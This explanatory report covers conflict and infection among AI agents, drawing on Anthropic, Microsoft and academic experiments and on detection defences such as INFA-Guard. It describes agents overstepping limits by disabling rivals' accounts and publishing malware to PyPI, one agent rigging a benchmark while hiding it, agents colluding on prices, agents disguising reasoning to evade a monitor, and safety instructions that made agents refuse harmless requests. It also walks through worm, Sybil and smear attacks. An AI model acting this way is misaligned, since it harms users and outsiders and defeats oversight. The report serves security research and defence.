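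The count of runs that ended by force doesn't separate a model's willingness to use force from its skill at using it. A weaker model might try to lock out its rivals just as often but fail, and its runs would count as unsettled.

The results only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that the ability to cooperate is separate from a model's other capabilities. Mythos 5, the newer model, was much better than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at ending a conflict, but it was not clearly more restrained at the start. A more capable model can also do more damage before it stops.

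### What the agents did when they made peace

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They wrote to each other in text files and commit messages. They apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had behaved badly by hiding a program.

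Anthropic suspects that avoiding such conflicts takes the habit of considering what other agents want and how they will react, and the judgement to stop and defer to a person when a situation is ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents and kept escalating. The judgement to defer is difficult to train because owners also want agents that get past obstacles unsupervised, and in this case the obstacle was another agent.

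Both suggestions are explanations after the fact. Anthropic doesn't report any runs in which it told the agents about each other at the start. Such runs would help show whether the older models can't take other agents' goals into account or merely lacked the information.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to measure how well the backend performed in each language and keep the winner. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to get caught. The other two agents lost and handed over the backend. Rust programs tend to be fast, so a performance contest was likely to favour Rust anyway.

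Anthropic counts the agents' graceful concession as a resolution but notes that the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the post, makes the same point in its title. The manager who asked for Go might have chosen it because the shop's programmers know it, which no performance test would measure. Unlike a tournament, a truce in which the agents stop and ask a person leaves that decision with the managers.

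Agents can also reach agreements at the expense of people outside the group, such as customers who would be better off if the agents competed. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

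### Whether the agents were malicious

The agents in the migration experiment fit the definition of an active malicious agent because they attacked other agents, but they were neither planted nor infected.

Anthropic's use of the word "malicious" has varied. Its June 2026 *System Card* describes agents that killed each other's processes and disguised their own, but reports that monitoring found no "overtly malicious actions". The August post calls similar conduct malicious. The *System Card* may have reserved the word for agents that intended harm, while the post applies it to what the agents and their code did.

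If attacks are defined by conduct, an investigator does not have to establish what a model intended. But the definition needs a limit, or any accident between agents would count as an attack.

Another of Anthropic's experiments may be a borderline case. Agents had to get jobs through a system with little capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The effect was much like a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a system until nobody can use it. But the agents were only trying to get their own jobs done, and unlike the agents in the migration experiment, they didn't choose other agents as targets.

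It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the damage. In the shop example, the three managers each gave a sensible order, the person who set up the server gave the agents too much power over it, and the developer sold a model that used that power. If an attacker had planted one of the agents, an investigator could at least look for the attacker.

### Hostility, overzealousness or a bad set-up

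The best evidence for hostile intent is the concealment, because disguising a script is harder to explain as a mistake than stopping a colleague's program. At least one agent also recognised the harm it could do. When a Mythos Preview agent was considering whether to revoke the others' access, it described the step as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the live service unusable.

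The attacks look more like a means of finishing the migration than acts of hostility. The agents stopped attacking when they found another way out, and many apologised and cleaned up, which an agent that wanted to hurt its rivals would have little reason to do.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents can take their instructions too literally. A person who tells an agent to buy new shoes also cares about the size, price and delivery date, and expects the agent to know that. Similarly, someone who asks for a migration presumably doesn't want the agent to lock colleagues out of the server to complete it.

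The *System Card* offers some support for this. It reports that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity in some cases indicated awareness of crossing a line. But a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found no sign that the model had unexpected goals of its own. In one case from internal use, an agent cited its supervising agent's order as permission to edit a running job, although both had noted that a human had forbidden it. Anthropic likewise maintains that its models kept to their assigned exercises even in the incidents where they acted against real organisations.

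However, "overzealous" is a closer description of the agents than "literal". Disabling a rival's account isn't literally part of a request to rewrite a program, but the agents treated the goal as permission for whatever would achieve it.

Several security specialists put more of the blame on the set-up. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs BreachLock, says conflict is foreseeable when agents have competing objectives and the means to act. Kevin Surace, who heads Token, denies that the AI became evil and blames the combination of intelligence, autonomy and excessive privilege. Both men lead security companies, the kind of business that would supply the remedy, but their argument is sound. An agent can't normally disable another user's account without administrator rights, and at least one agent had full rights over the machine. Anthropic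 had also hidden the agents from each other and given them jobs that couldn't all succeed.

The set-up largely explains why the fighting started, since every model fought. But how a conflict ended depended heavily on the model. Under the same conditions, Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, while Opus 4.6 mostly didn't.

Changing one condition at a time would narrow down the cause further. If agents that know about each other from the start still disable accounts, ignorance of each other isn't the main cause. If agents without administrator rights look for other ways to sabotage their rivals, removing those rights limits the damage but doesn't remove the tendency to sabotage.

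In the same article, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that an attacker could make an agent believe it is under attack by changing the shared environment, without taking over the agent itself. For example, someone who can delete an agent's files might provoke it into attacking another agent that had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, but it is plausible because the agents readily assumed sabotage.

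Krell also claims that the agents didn't report their harmful actions to their operators. Anthropic's account contradicts this for many of the truces, in which agents wrote down what they had done and asked for a person to intervene.

### A similar conflict in Anthropic's own systems

Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had observed in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't identify the behaviour in the post. A likely candidate appears in the *System Card*, published two months earlier. Anthropic found one instance of what it calls a "multiagent turf war" while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.

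The agents in that case were supposed to solve maths problems. A fault in the software that launched them caused some to start in the same folder, where they had to share files, tools and a request limit. Many of the agents killed others and tried to avoid being killed. They gave their processes misleading names, launched decoys and wrote background scripts to kill duplicates.

Some agents also mistakenly believed there was a filter that read their reasoning and shut them down when it found certain keywords, so they decided to reason in disguised vocabulary. This did nothing to protect them.

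This kind of conflict therefore does not require contradictory orders. The agents could all have solved their maths problems, but a shared folder and a shared limit were enough to cause conflict. It may not require administrator rights either, since programs running under the same user account can usually stop one another.

In both cases, the agents lost work or were interrupted and had to guess why. The agents in the migration experiment mistook colleagues with different orders for enemies. Some of the maths agents made the opposite mistake and blamed a filter for other agents' actions.

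Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare, but it is describing all the internal use it monitored, and many of those agents presumably never shared a workspace with an unfamiliar agent. An owner would need to know how often agents fight when they do share one. That rate can't be estimated from a single case, though it isn't reassuring that many agents fought in that one.

### Evidence beyond Claude

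Anthropic tested only its own models, and all three agents in a run were copies of the same model. Copies tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them picked the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in the repository. Three identical agents might escalate together, each answering one kill script with another. They might also agree on a truce more easily, because an argument that convinces one is likely to convince the others. A team of different models could therefore do better or worse.

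No one seems to have independently replicated the findings. Anthropic had little to gain from showing its agents attacking each other, so there is no obvious reason to suspect that it exaggerated the attacks. An outside check is more important for the comparison that favours its newer models over its older ones.

Some related work covers other models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight widely used models from several developers in a game in which each agent held information that the others needed. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and all had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Some models withheld the information anyway. Conflicting goals can't explain this, since the agents all had the same goal. The paper points to a gap between the instructions and the incentives, because agents gained nothing themselves by sending information. It calls the withholding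 sabotage, but withholding is much milder than disabling another agent's account.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. An earlier report in the same line of work described models from across the industry that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Some models from developers other than Anthropic will therefore also do harm to achieve a goal in a test, although this doesn't show how they would treat a rival agent.

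The closest thing to a conflict between agents from different developers is a 16-day simulation by Emergence, a start-up that helps small businesses build AI applications. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven identical simulated worlds, each run by different AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Agents lied, stole, tried to conceal their activities and in one scenario voted to "kill" another agent. But the researchers had deliberately exposed the agents to phishing and misinformation, and the agents in the scenario with the vote had accepted false information without checking it. The simulation therefore can't show whether those models would attack each other without an attacker present.

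## Evidence from live systems

Most of the experiments described so far ran on small systems that researchers had set up for them. A few reports come from live systems, such as a company's internal network, a shared chat server and the public internet. In some, a person attacked an agent, and in others an agent attacked ordinary computers. Few involve one agent harming another, so it matters who sent the harmful content in each case and who received it.

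### Microsoft's network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human owner. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without anyone asking. The agents posted on a forum, sent private messages, paid each other and traded goods. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

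The platform ran in a sandbox, and the researchers played the attacker. But the agents had already spent weeks talking to each other and building reputations, unlike the agents in most laboratory tests.

In one attack, the researchers released a worm. They sent a single agent a message presented as a relay game, with instructions to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the message to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes. In total, it triggered over 100 language model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

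No agent in the group refused, and the worm stopped only because the agents reached their limits on tool use. This was one chain through six agents, so it doesn't show that the worm would have spread across the whole platform.

Microsoft Research's claim that tests of isolated agents can't reproduce any of its attacks is only partly true of the worm. A test of one agent could have shown that the agent hands over wallet data and forwards the request when a stranger asks, but not the loop or the size of the bill.

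In another attack, the researchers got one agent to post a false warning that a second agent was behaving suspiciously. They nudged a few other agents to vote for the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

The pile-on was less spontaneous than these totals suggest. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each, some of them at the researchers' prompting. The invented evidence is more worrying than the number of comments, because an agent that read the thread later would have seen what looked like accounts from several witnesses.

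The researchers also used one agent to get private information out of another. They told the first agent that it was the second's "onboarding buddy" and should report back on how the second was set up. The first agent turned this short instruction into a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent passed it all to the attacker.

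The attacker's message gave the go-between a new task beyond relaying a file, but the go-between never copied the message. A filter that looks for repeated text, like the one Cohen and colleagues built against Morris II, would therefore have found little to match. The second agent saw only a polite request from a fellow agent, with no sign of the attacker.

### Checks that led back to the attacker

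A careful agent might ask others to confirm a claim before acting on it. The researchers exploited this with a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. They registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm it, so a victim that checked with them was still asking the attacker.

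Many agents complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarised each conversation and gave the times and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, so the text could keep influencing it, as AgentWorm's does through AGENTS.md. One agent claimed it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs had no record of this.

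The researchers varied the wording and timing to make the three senders look unrelated, but one victim received all three messages within eight seconds. Software could have flagged that coincidence, or the fact that the three accounts vouched only for each other, without judging whether the audit was real.

Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't report how many agents it contacted or what share resisted, so the experiment shows the method can work but not how reliably. Microsoft Research also doesn't give results for each model. If older models accounted for most of the failures, the results would be less worrying for a company that uses newer ones.

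Microsoft argues in a later post that the network setting makes agents more vulnerable. In its earlier simulated marketplace, prompt injections worked on smaller models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. On the network, even GPT-5 struggled. But the network's agents all ran on GPT models, so the comparison involves different models as well as different settings. Microsoft would have to run the same model in both settings to separate the two effects.

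### The agents that became cautious

A few agents adopted protective habits without being specifically asked to. One began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions told it only to protect its owner's private data. Another responded to the discussion of the attacks with a privacy manifesto, which became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

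The manifesto may have caused those refusals, but Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates from before and after it appeared. The agents had also seen discussion of the attacks, which might have made them more careful even without the manifesto.

Relying on such warnings would be risky, because the smear campaign was itself a security warning and spread through the same forum and votes as the manifesto. An agent that has learned to heed its peers' warnings may be harder to rob, but it may also be easier to turn against an innocent agent.

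### Six agents on a chat server

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted shell access. The agents talked to their owners, each other and the researchers on Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

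In the clearest case of harm between agents, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and then added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. One was a security test day, when Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down.

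When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. It also shared the link to the constitution with a third agent, Jarvis. Ash had become an infected agent, because the constitution had changed its behaviour and Ash had passed it on.

The two recipients are harder to classify. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis followed the constitution. They describe the sharing as extending the attacker's control to a second agent, but receiving a link doesn't by itself put an agent under the attacker's control. They also call the sharing unprompted, although they report that other agents had asked about the document.

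Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, the most resistant of the five models in the AgentWorm trials. The worm in those trials used direct requests to change a file, whereas the person who manipulated Ash first got it to cooperate on something harmless and changed the content later. A model's resistance to direct requests evidently doesn't guarantee that it will resist this kind of manipulation.

In another case, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and designed their own coordination protocol. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, so it cost little. Flux also set up a scheduled job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. That job might have mattered more, since it would have kept running on the owner's server after everyone had forgotten about it.

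After the two weeks ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and falsely warned it that a certain man was trying to harm the owner. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and several members of the laboratory received it within minutes. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended. The known recipients were people, but the researcher had also told Ash to get other agents to spread the story.

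The agents resisted some attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system announcement containing encoded instructions. Any agent that obeyed them would have sent its identifier to an outside address and spread a false alarm about lost data. The agent decoded the text, recognised what the instructions would do and refused to publish the announcement. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

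The fake announcement had many signs of an attack, including encoding and false urgency, whereas the constitution looked like a shared project. This matches the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, in which models flagged heavily disguised text much more often than plainer text.

A researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira agreed, but Doug refused. When they compared notes in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and she decided to stop complying.

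The same two agents made a weaker check on another occasion. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account, which would have given the same answer if an impostor had controlled it. They also congratulated each other on spotting the trick, although both had relied on the same evidence. As in Microsoft's fake audit, the second opinion added little because it wasn't independent.

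Shapira and colleagues present these as case studies, and they didn't record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run. An infection would have had trouble spreading far on this server without human help.

### When the sender may be a person

Agents with different owners also meet outside research projects, above all on Moltbook. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered there in its first weeks, but registrations are a poor guide to how many separate agents were active. A person can also tell an agent what to post, so a hostile post doesn't prove that its author is a malicious agent. Microsoft Research mentions that spam and scams flooded an agents-only network soon after its launch, but this doesn't show that any agent obeyed the harmful content.

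Papadopoulos and colleagues' search of Moltbook is more informative because they looked for posts that had passed through several agents and found no clear case.

Harmful skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub raise a similar problem. The publisher may well be a person, and the victims are the agents that install the skill. Counting the skills a scanner blocks can show how often people try to publish harmful ones, but not how many agents installed one before the scanner caught it, or whether any of those agents recommended it to others.

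According to an October 2026 TechRadar report, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for any agent that loaded it to install a malicious package and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage.

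Unlike AgentWorm, this attack relied on a new file in a folder where someone might start an agent. Forever Security reproduced it on two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In the AgentWorm trials, Kimi often had the worm in its AGENTS.md and still blocked the payload, so TechRadar goes too far in concluding that agents will act on anything in such a file.

Forever Security couldn't establish how the file got there. It assumes that a browser saved the file automatically from a compromised website, in which case the sender was probably a person. Nothing in the account suggests that another agent sent the file, or that the file contained instructions for its victim to pass it on. The package recommended in the file was two years old and came from an earlier malware campaign, so the attackers had apparently found a new way to deliver it.

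### A package that ran on 15 real systems

In one case from 2026, an agent sent malware to strangers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

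Set-up instructions for the fictional company's programmers named a software package that didn't exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's login details to the model, which used them to get further into the security company's systems.

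The recipients were computers that installed software automatically. Anthropic describes only one of the 15 and reports no LLM agent among them. Coding agents install packages from the same registry, so a coding agent could easily have been among the victims.

Anthropic had asked the model to attack only a fictional target. No attacker had planted or infected the model. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated.

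Anthropic at first regarded this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, but later withdrew that view because the model had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real. When the researchers reran the model from points partway through the test with clearer evidence, it admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

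The assessment does include one example of a model influencing another. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught the incident, and the monitor missed it because it accepted Mythos 5's arguments that the environment was simulated. As far as anyone knows, Mythos 5 wasn't trying to deceive a monitor, but its mistaken reasoning misled this one much as a deliberate lie would have.

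The package was one of several such incidents. Anthropic eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It reports that each run involved a single Claude instance that did not try to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a further case from August 2026, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Greenblatt (2026) recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

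### Whether anyone has confirmed an infection in ordinary use

A confirmed case would be one where, outside a test, an agent sent harmful content to an agent with a different owner and the content changed what the second agent did. None of the reports above documents such a case. The table shows how close each report comes.

| Case | Who sent the harmful content | Who received it | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
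| Microsoft's worm | Researchers, then the infected agents | Agents acting for other people | Attack test on an internal platform |
| Ash's constitution | A researcher, then Ash | Flux and Jarvis, with no reported effect | Attack test on a chat server |
| Self-spreading Moltbook posts | Mostly a few accounts | Any agent that read them | Ordinary use |
| Hostile AGENTS.md file | Unknown, probably a person | One customer's computer | Ordinary use |
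| Python package | Mythos 5 | 15 real systems | Misconfigured evaluation |
| Hugging Face attack | Agents in the evaluation | Other agents, and Hugging Face | Evaluation |

Microsoft's worm is the closest example to an attack in the wild, since it spread between agents that acted for different people. The only difference is that the researchers released it themselves on a closed platform.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened, because victims often don't notice. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, neither of the first two it reached had detected the intrusion. Both were ordinary break-ins, which companies have decades of experience looking for. An infected agent can do its harm through messages that look like normal work, and in Microsoft's onboarding attack the attacker's involvement was invisible after the first step. To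 confirm an infection, an investigator would probably need records from at least two owners, and neither would have a reason to share them until somebody suspected an attack.

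## Detecting and containing a malicious agent

Victims often don't notice these attacks, so a system's owner can't wait for signs of damage before acting. The owner can try to catch a malicious agent while it works, or set up the system to limit what such an agent can reach.

### A reviewer without a memory

Auto-GPT, an early agent that could edit files and run code, had a "continuous" mode that let it act without a person authorising each step. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Talebirad and Nadiri, 2023) suggested that an oracle agent could review each sensitive task and judge whether it was malicious. This was one of the early proposals for catching harmful actions.

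The oracle is stateless. It judges each request only by its text and keeps no memory between reviews, so an attacker has no memory to corrupt. AgentWorm would have no file to persist in, and the researcher who won Ash's cooperation with a shared constitution would have had to start over at every review.

However, a stateless reviewer is weak against slow attacks. In Microsoft's onboarding attack, every question was polite, and only the whole series revealed how much one agent was extracting from another. A reviewer that saw one message at a time would probably have approved them all. The reviewer also needs context to tell a routine command from an alarming one, and if the agent under review supplies that context, the agent can lie.

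The oracle is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written. It could follow an injected instruction or accept a false explanation, just as Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. An attacker can also keep rewording a request until the oracle approves it. The oracle keeps no record of rejected requests, so other software has to count them.

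A person who approves each step can check it against what they asked for. In the false-error attack, a user who only wanted to see a file could have refused to run it as a program, if the approval request clearly said that this was about to happen. The main drawback is the time approval takes, and people who approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them. Approval is more practical when limited to a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

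Talebirad and Nadiri also proposed a supervisor agent that could halt other agents, and a rule that a new agent gets only connections and properties its creator already has. The rule would stop an agent from getting around its own limits by launching a more powerful one. The supervisor is riskier, because an attacker who took it over could stop the whole team. Talebirad and Nadiri didn't test any of these ideas.

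### Warnings and vaccines

An owner can also prepare the agents themselves to resist an attack. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of doing this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One agent, Atlas, managed the project, another, Deng, operated the laboratory robot, and the others handled tasks such as literature reviews and data analysis. All seven could send messages and run code.

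The team's job was to improve a crystalline material. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction to carry out a reaction that would blow up the laboratory, along with a false reason for doing so. They never sent it to Atlas, whose authority would have helped it spread, or to Deng, which would probably have obeyed at once without passing it on.

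The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter for copied text would have had trouble recognising it.

Two of the defences were safety instructions added to every agent's standing instructions. The other two were "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled an attack safely. In one such memory, the agent receives an urgent message from Atlas asking it to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. Neither the instructions nor the memories mentioned explosions. Each type of defence had a passive form, in which the agent only refuses, and an active form, in which it also warns the others.

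Peigné and colleagues ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models from 2024. To measure cooperation, they took 30 agents with message histories from earlier runs, added a defence, and gave each agent six harmless but unusual instructions. The table averages the results over the five models. (The paper's own averages for cooperation differ by about one percentage point from the averages of its per-model figures.)

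| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77% | 88% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 54% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 60% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

Active vaccines prevented the explosion in 162 of 180 runs and active instructions in 158, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The vaccines' clear advantage was that agents given them kept accepting harmless requests.

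The results differed widely between models. With either kind of safety instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented the explosion in every run, up from 81% without a defence. But the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and 17% with the active one. GPT-4o mini prevented the explosion in half the runs both without a defence and with the passive vaccine, and in 86% with the active vaccine.

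Any run without an explosion counted as a success, even if the agents had failed to operate the robot. This may be why, without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, did as well as the more capable GPT-4 Turbo.

### Why cautious agents refused harmless requests

Peigné and colleagues observed that the safest agents tended to be more suspicious and therefore less cooperative. This may be because the safety instructions told agents to look out for attempts to get around their rules but gave no example of a harmful request. The test requests were harmless but strange, so an agent had little except their strangeness to judge them by. The vaccine described one specific, obviously harmful request, so an agent could compare new requests with it.

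Nobody has tested this explanation. A safety instruction that included the microscope example would show whether the example matters more than the false memory.

The test used only unusual requests, so the 17% acceptance rate doesn't mean agents would refuse most everyday work. But a team depends on unusual requests when something goes wrong. An orchestrator might, for instance, tell a tester to drop its work and restore yesterday's files. The short warning that stopped the mind viruses might cause similar refusals.

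The defences could also help an attacker. Agents that warn each other can spread false warnings, as they did on Microsoft's forum. An attacker who could write to the memory that holds the vaccine could insert the opposite lesson, such as a memory of being thanked for obeying a strange request.

### How INFA-Guard finds infected agents

A guard outside the team can compare all the agents' messages, whereas vaccines leave each agent to recognise an attack from only the messages it receives. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that earlier guards of this kind divided agents into attackers and benign agents, and so overlooked agents that the attackers had already won over.

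The guard was tested on groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. In each round, an agent reads its neighbours' answers and may revise its own. The attackers use misleading arguments, false memories or harmful tool instructions. An agent counts as infected if it isn't an attacker, resisted the attack at the start and has since given in. An infected agent doesn't have to copy the attacker's text, so this definition is broader than the one used for worms.

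After each round, INFA-Guard converts every agent's replies into embeddings. It records the latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds. The change helps distinguish infected agents, which switch sides during the discussion, from attackers, which are hostile from the start. A graph neural network, which combines each agent's record with its neighbours' records, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

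The guard also uses the topology. An agent can catch an infection only from a neighbour, so a supposedly infected agent with no suspicious neighbours is probably a mistake. During training, the model receives a penalty for such guesses:

penalty = P × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²

Here P is the probability that the agent is infected, A is the highest attacker probability among its neighbours, and B is the highest infection probability among them. If P is 0.8 and both A and B are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If A rises to 0.9 because one neighbour looks like an attacker, the penalty falls below 0.01.

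In use, the guard smooths the infection probability so that one odd reply doesn't count for too much:

smoothed value = 0.3 × new estimate + 0.7 × previous smoothed value

If the guard suspects an isolated agent, it checks how much the agent's smoothed value has risen. It clears the agent if the rise is less than 0.05 and the nearest known attacker is more than two links away. Otherwise it assumes it missed the source, and labels the most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or as infected. It does the same when an apparently benign agent's value rises by 0.05 or more. For example, a new estimate of 0.5 would raise a smoothed value from 0.2 to 0.29, enough for the guard to look for a source.

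INFA-Guard treats attackers and infected agents differently. It replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, which keeps the network's links intact. It leaves an infected agent in place but has another language model rewrite the agent's reply to remove the harmful content. The infected agent can then recover in later rounds as it reads more good answers than bad ones.

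### INFA-Guard's results

The table shows the share of agents that gave a wrong or harmful response after three rounds.

| Attack | GPT-4o mini, no guard | GPT-4o mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3, no guard | Qwen3, INFA-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading arguments, common-sense questions | 59% | 23% | 79% | 13% |
| Misleading arguments, general knowledge | 41% | 15% | 58% | 20% |
| Misleading arguments, mathematics | 18% | 7% | 11% | 3% |
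| Harmful tool instructions | 68% | 2% | 14% | 4% |
| False memories | 38% | 6% | 44% | 9% |

On average, INFA-Guard cut the rate from 43% to 10%. The "33%" reduction that Zhou and colleagues report is therefore in percentage points, and the rate fell by about three quarters. G-Safeguard, an earlier guard that looks only for attackers, brought the average down to 16%. AgentSafe, which restricts which data agents can share, cut tool attacks on Qwen3 to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim that INFA-Guard was the best in every test.

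Removing the original attackers can leave much of the problem in place. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues dealt with the attackers but left the infected agents alone. Attack success was higher than when they treated both groups, by 11% for false memories and 30% for harmful tool instructions. They don't say whether these are percentage points, but they probably are, because INFA-Guard's rates for these attacks on GPT-4o mini were only 6.1% and 2.1%, and relative increases of 11% and 30% would have added less than one point to either.

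The size of that effect seems to depend on the set-up. In the main tests on GPT-4o mini, G-Safeguard's success rates for the same two attacks were 12 and 11 points higher than INFA-Guard's, so the gap for tool attacks was much smaller than 30 points.

Some of INFA-Guard's success may come from GPT-4o, the model that rewrites the replies. Its instructions were to give the correct answer as well as remove harmful content, so a larger model was partly answering the questions for GPT-4o mini. When Zhou and colleagues removed the treatment step, the guard's performance dropped more than when they removed any other part.

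Replacing an attacker with a copy of another agent works well in a debate, where all the agents do the same job. In the online-shop team, replacing the coder with a copy of the reviewer would leave no agent to write the code. The rule that infections come from neighbours could also lead the guard to flag a harmless neighbour if the harm spread through a shared file that the map of messages doesn't show.

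INFA-Guard needs at least one round of conversation before it can detect anything, which is too late if the first message gets an agent to install malware. It was also trained on synthetic examples with known attackers, and real attacks may look different. An and colleagues ran 1,356 test cases on six widely used multi-agent systems and found that defences developed in simplified settings often failed to transfer. Those defences included G-Safeguard, whose experimental set-up INFA-Guard follows.

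INFA-Guard worked on larger groups than those it was trained on. With 50 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 9%, compared with 17% without a guard. It increased the models' input tokens by only 7% and their output tokens by 9%.

### How false alarms add up

Zhou and colleagues measured how many agents went wrong and how often the group succeeded, but not how often the guard wrongly flagged an agent. In a busy team, even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem.

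Suppose the shop's agents exchange 200 messages per job and complete 50 jobs a day, which makes 10,000 messages a day. Suppose also that five of these are malicious, and that a filter screens every message, catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The filter would catch four or five malicious messages a day and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. If an employee spent two minutes on each, the alarms would take up three and a half hours a day.

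The shop could save that time by having the filter block suspicious messages automatically, but if false alarms are independent, 87% of jobs would then lose at least one legitimate message. The chance that a job gets through 200 harmless messages without a false alarm is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13%. For 95% of jobs to lose no legitimate messages, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 3,900.

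In practice, false alarms would probably cluster, because a filter that flags one harmless request will tend to flag similar ones. They would then affect fewer jobs than if they occurred at random, but they might make some kinds of work almost impossible.

The shop could instead check only sensitive actions, as the oracle does. With five such actions per job, it would run 250 checks and get two or three false alarms a day, and 95% of jobs would run without interruption. But a message can spread an infection without triggering any sensitive action, as AgentWorm did on agents that never ran its payload.

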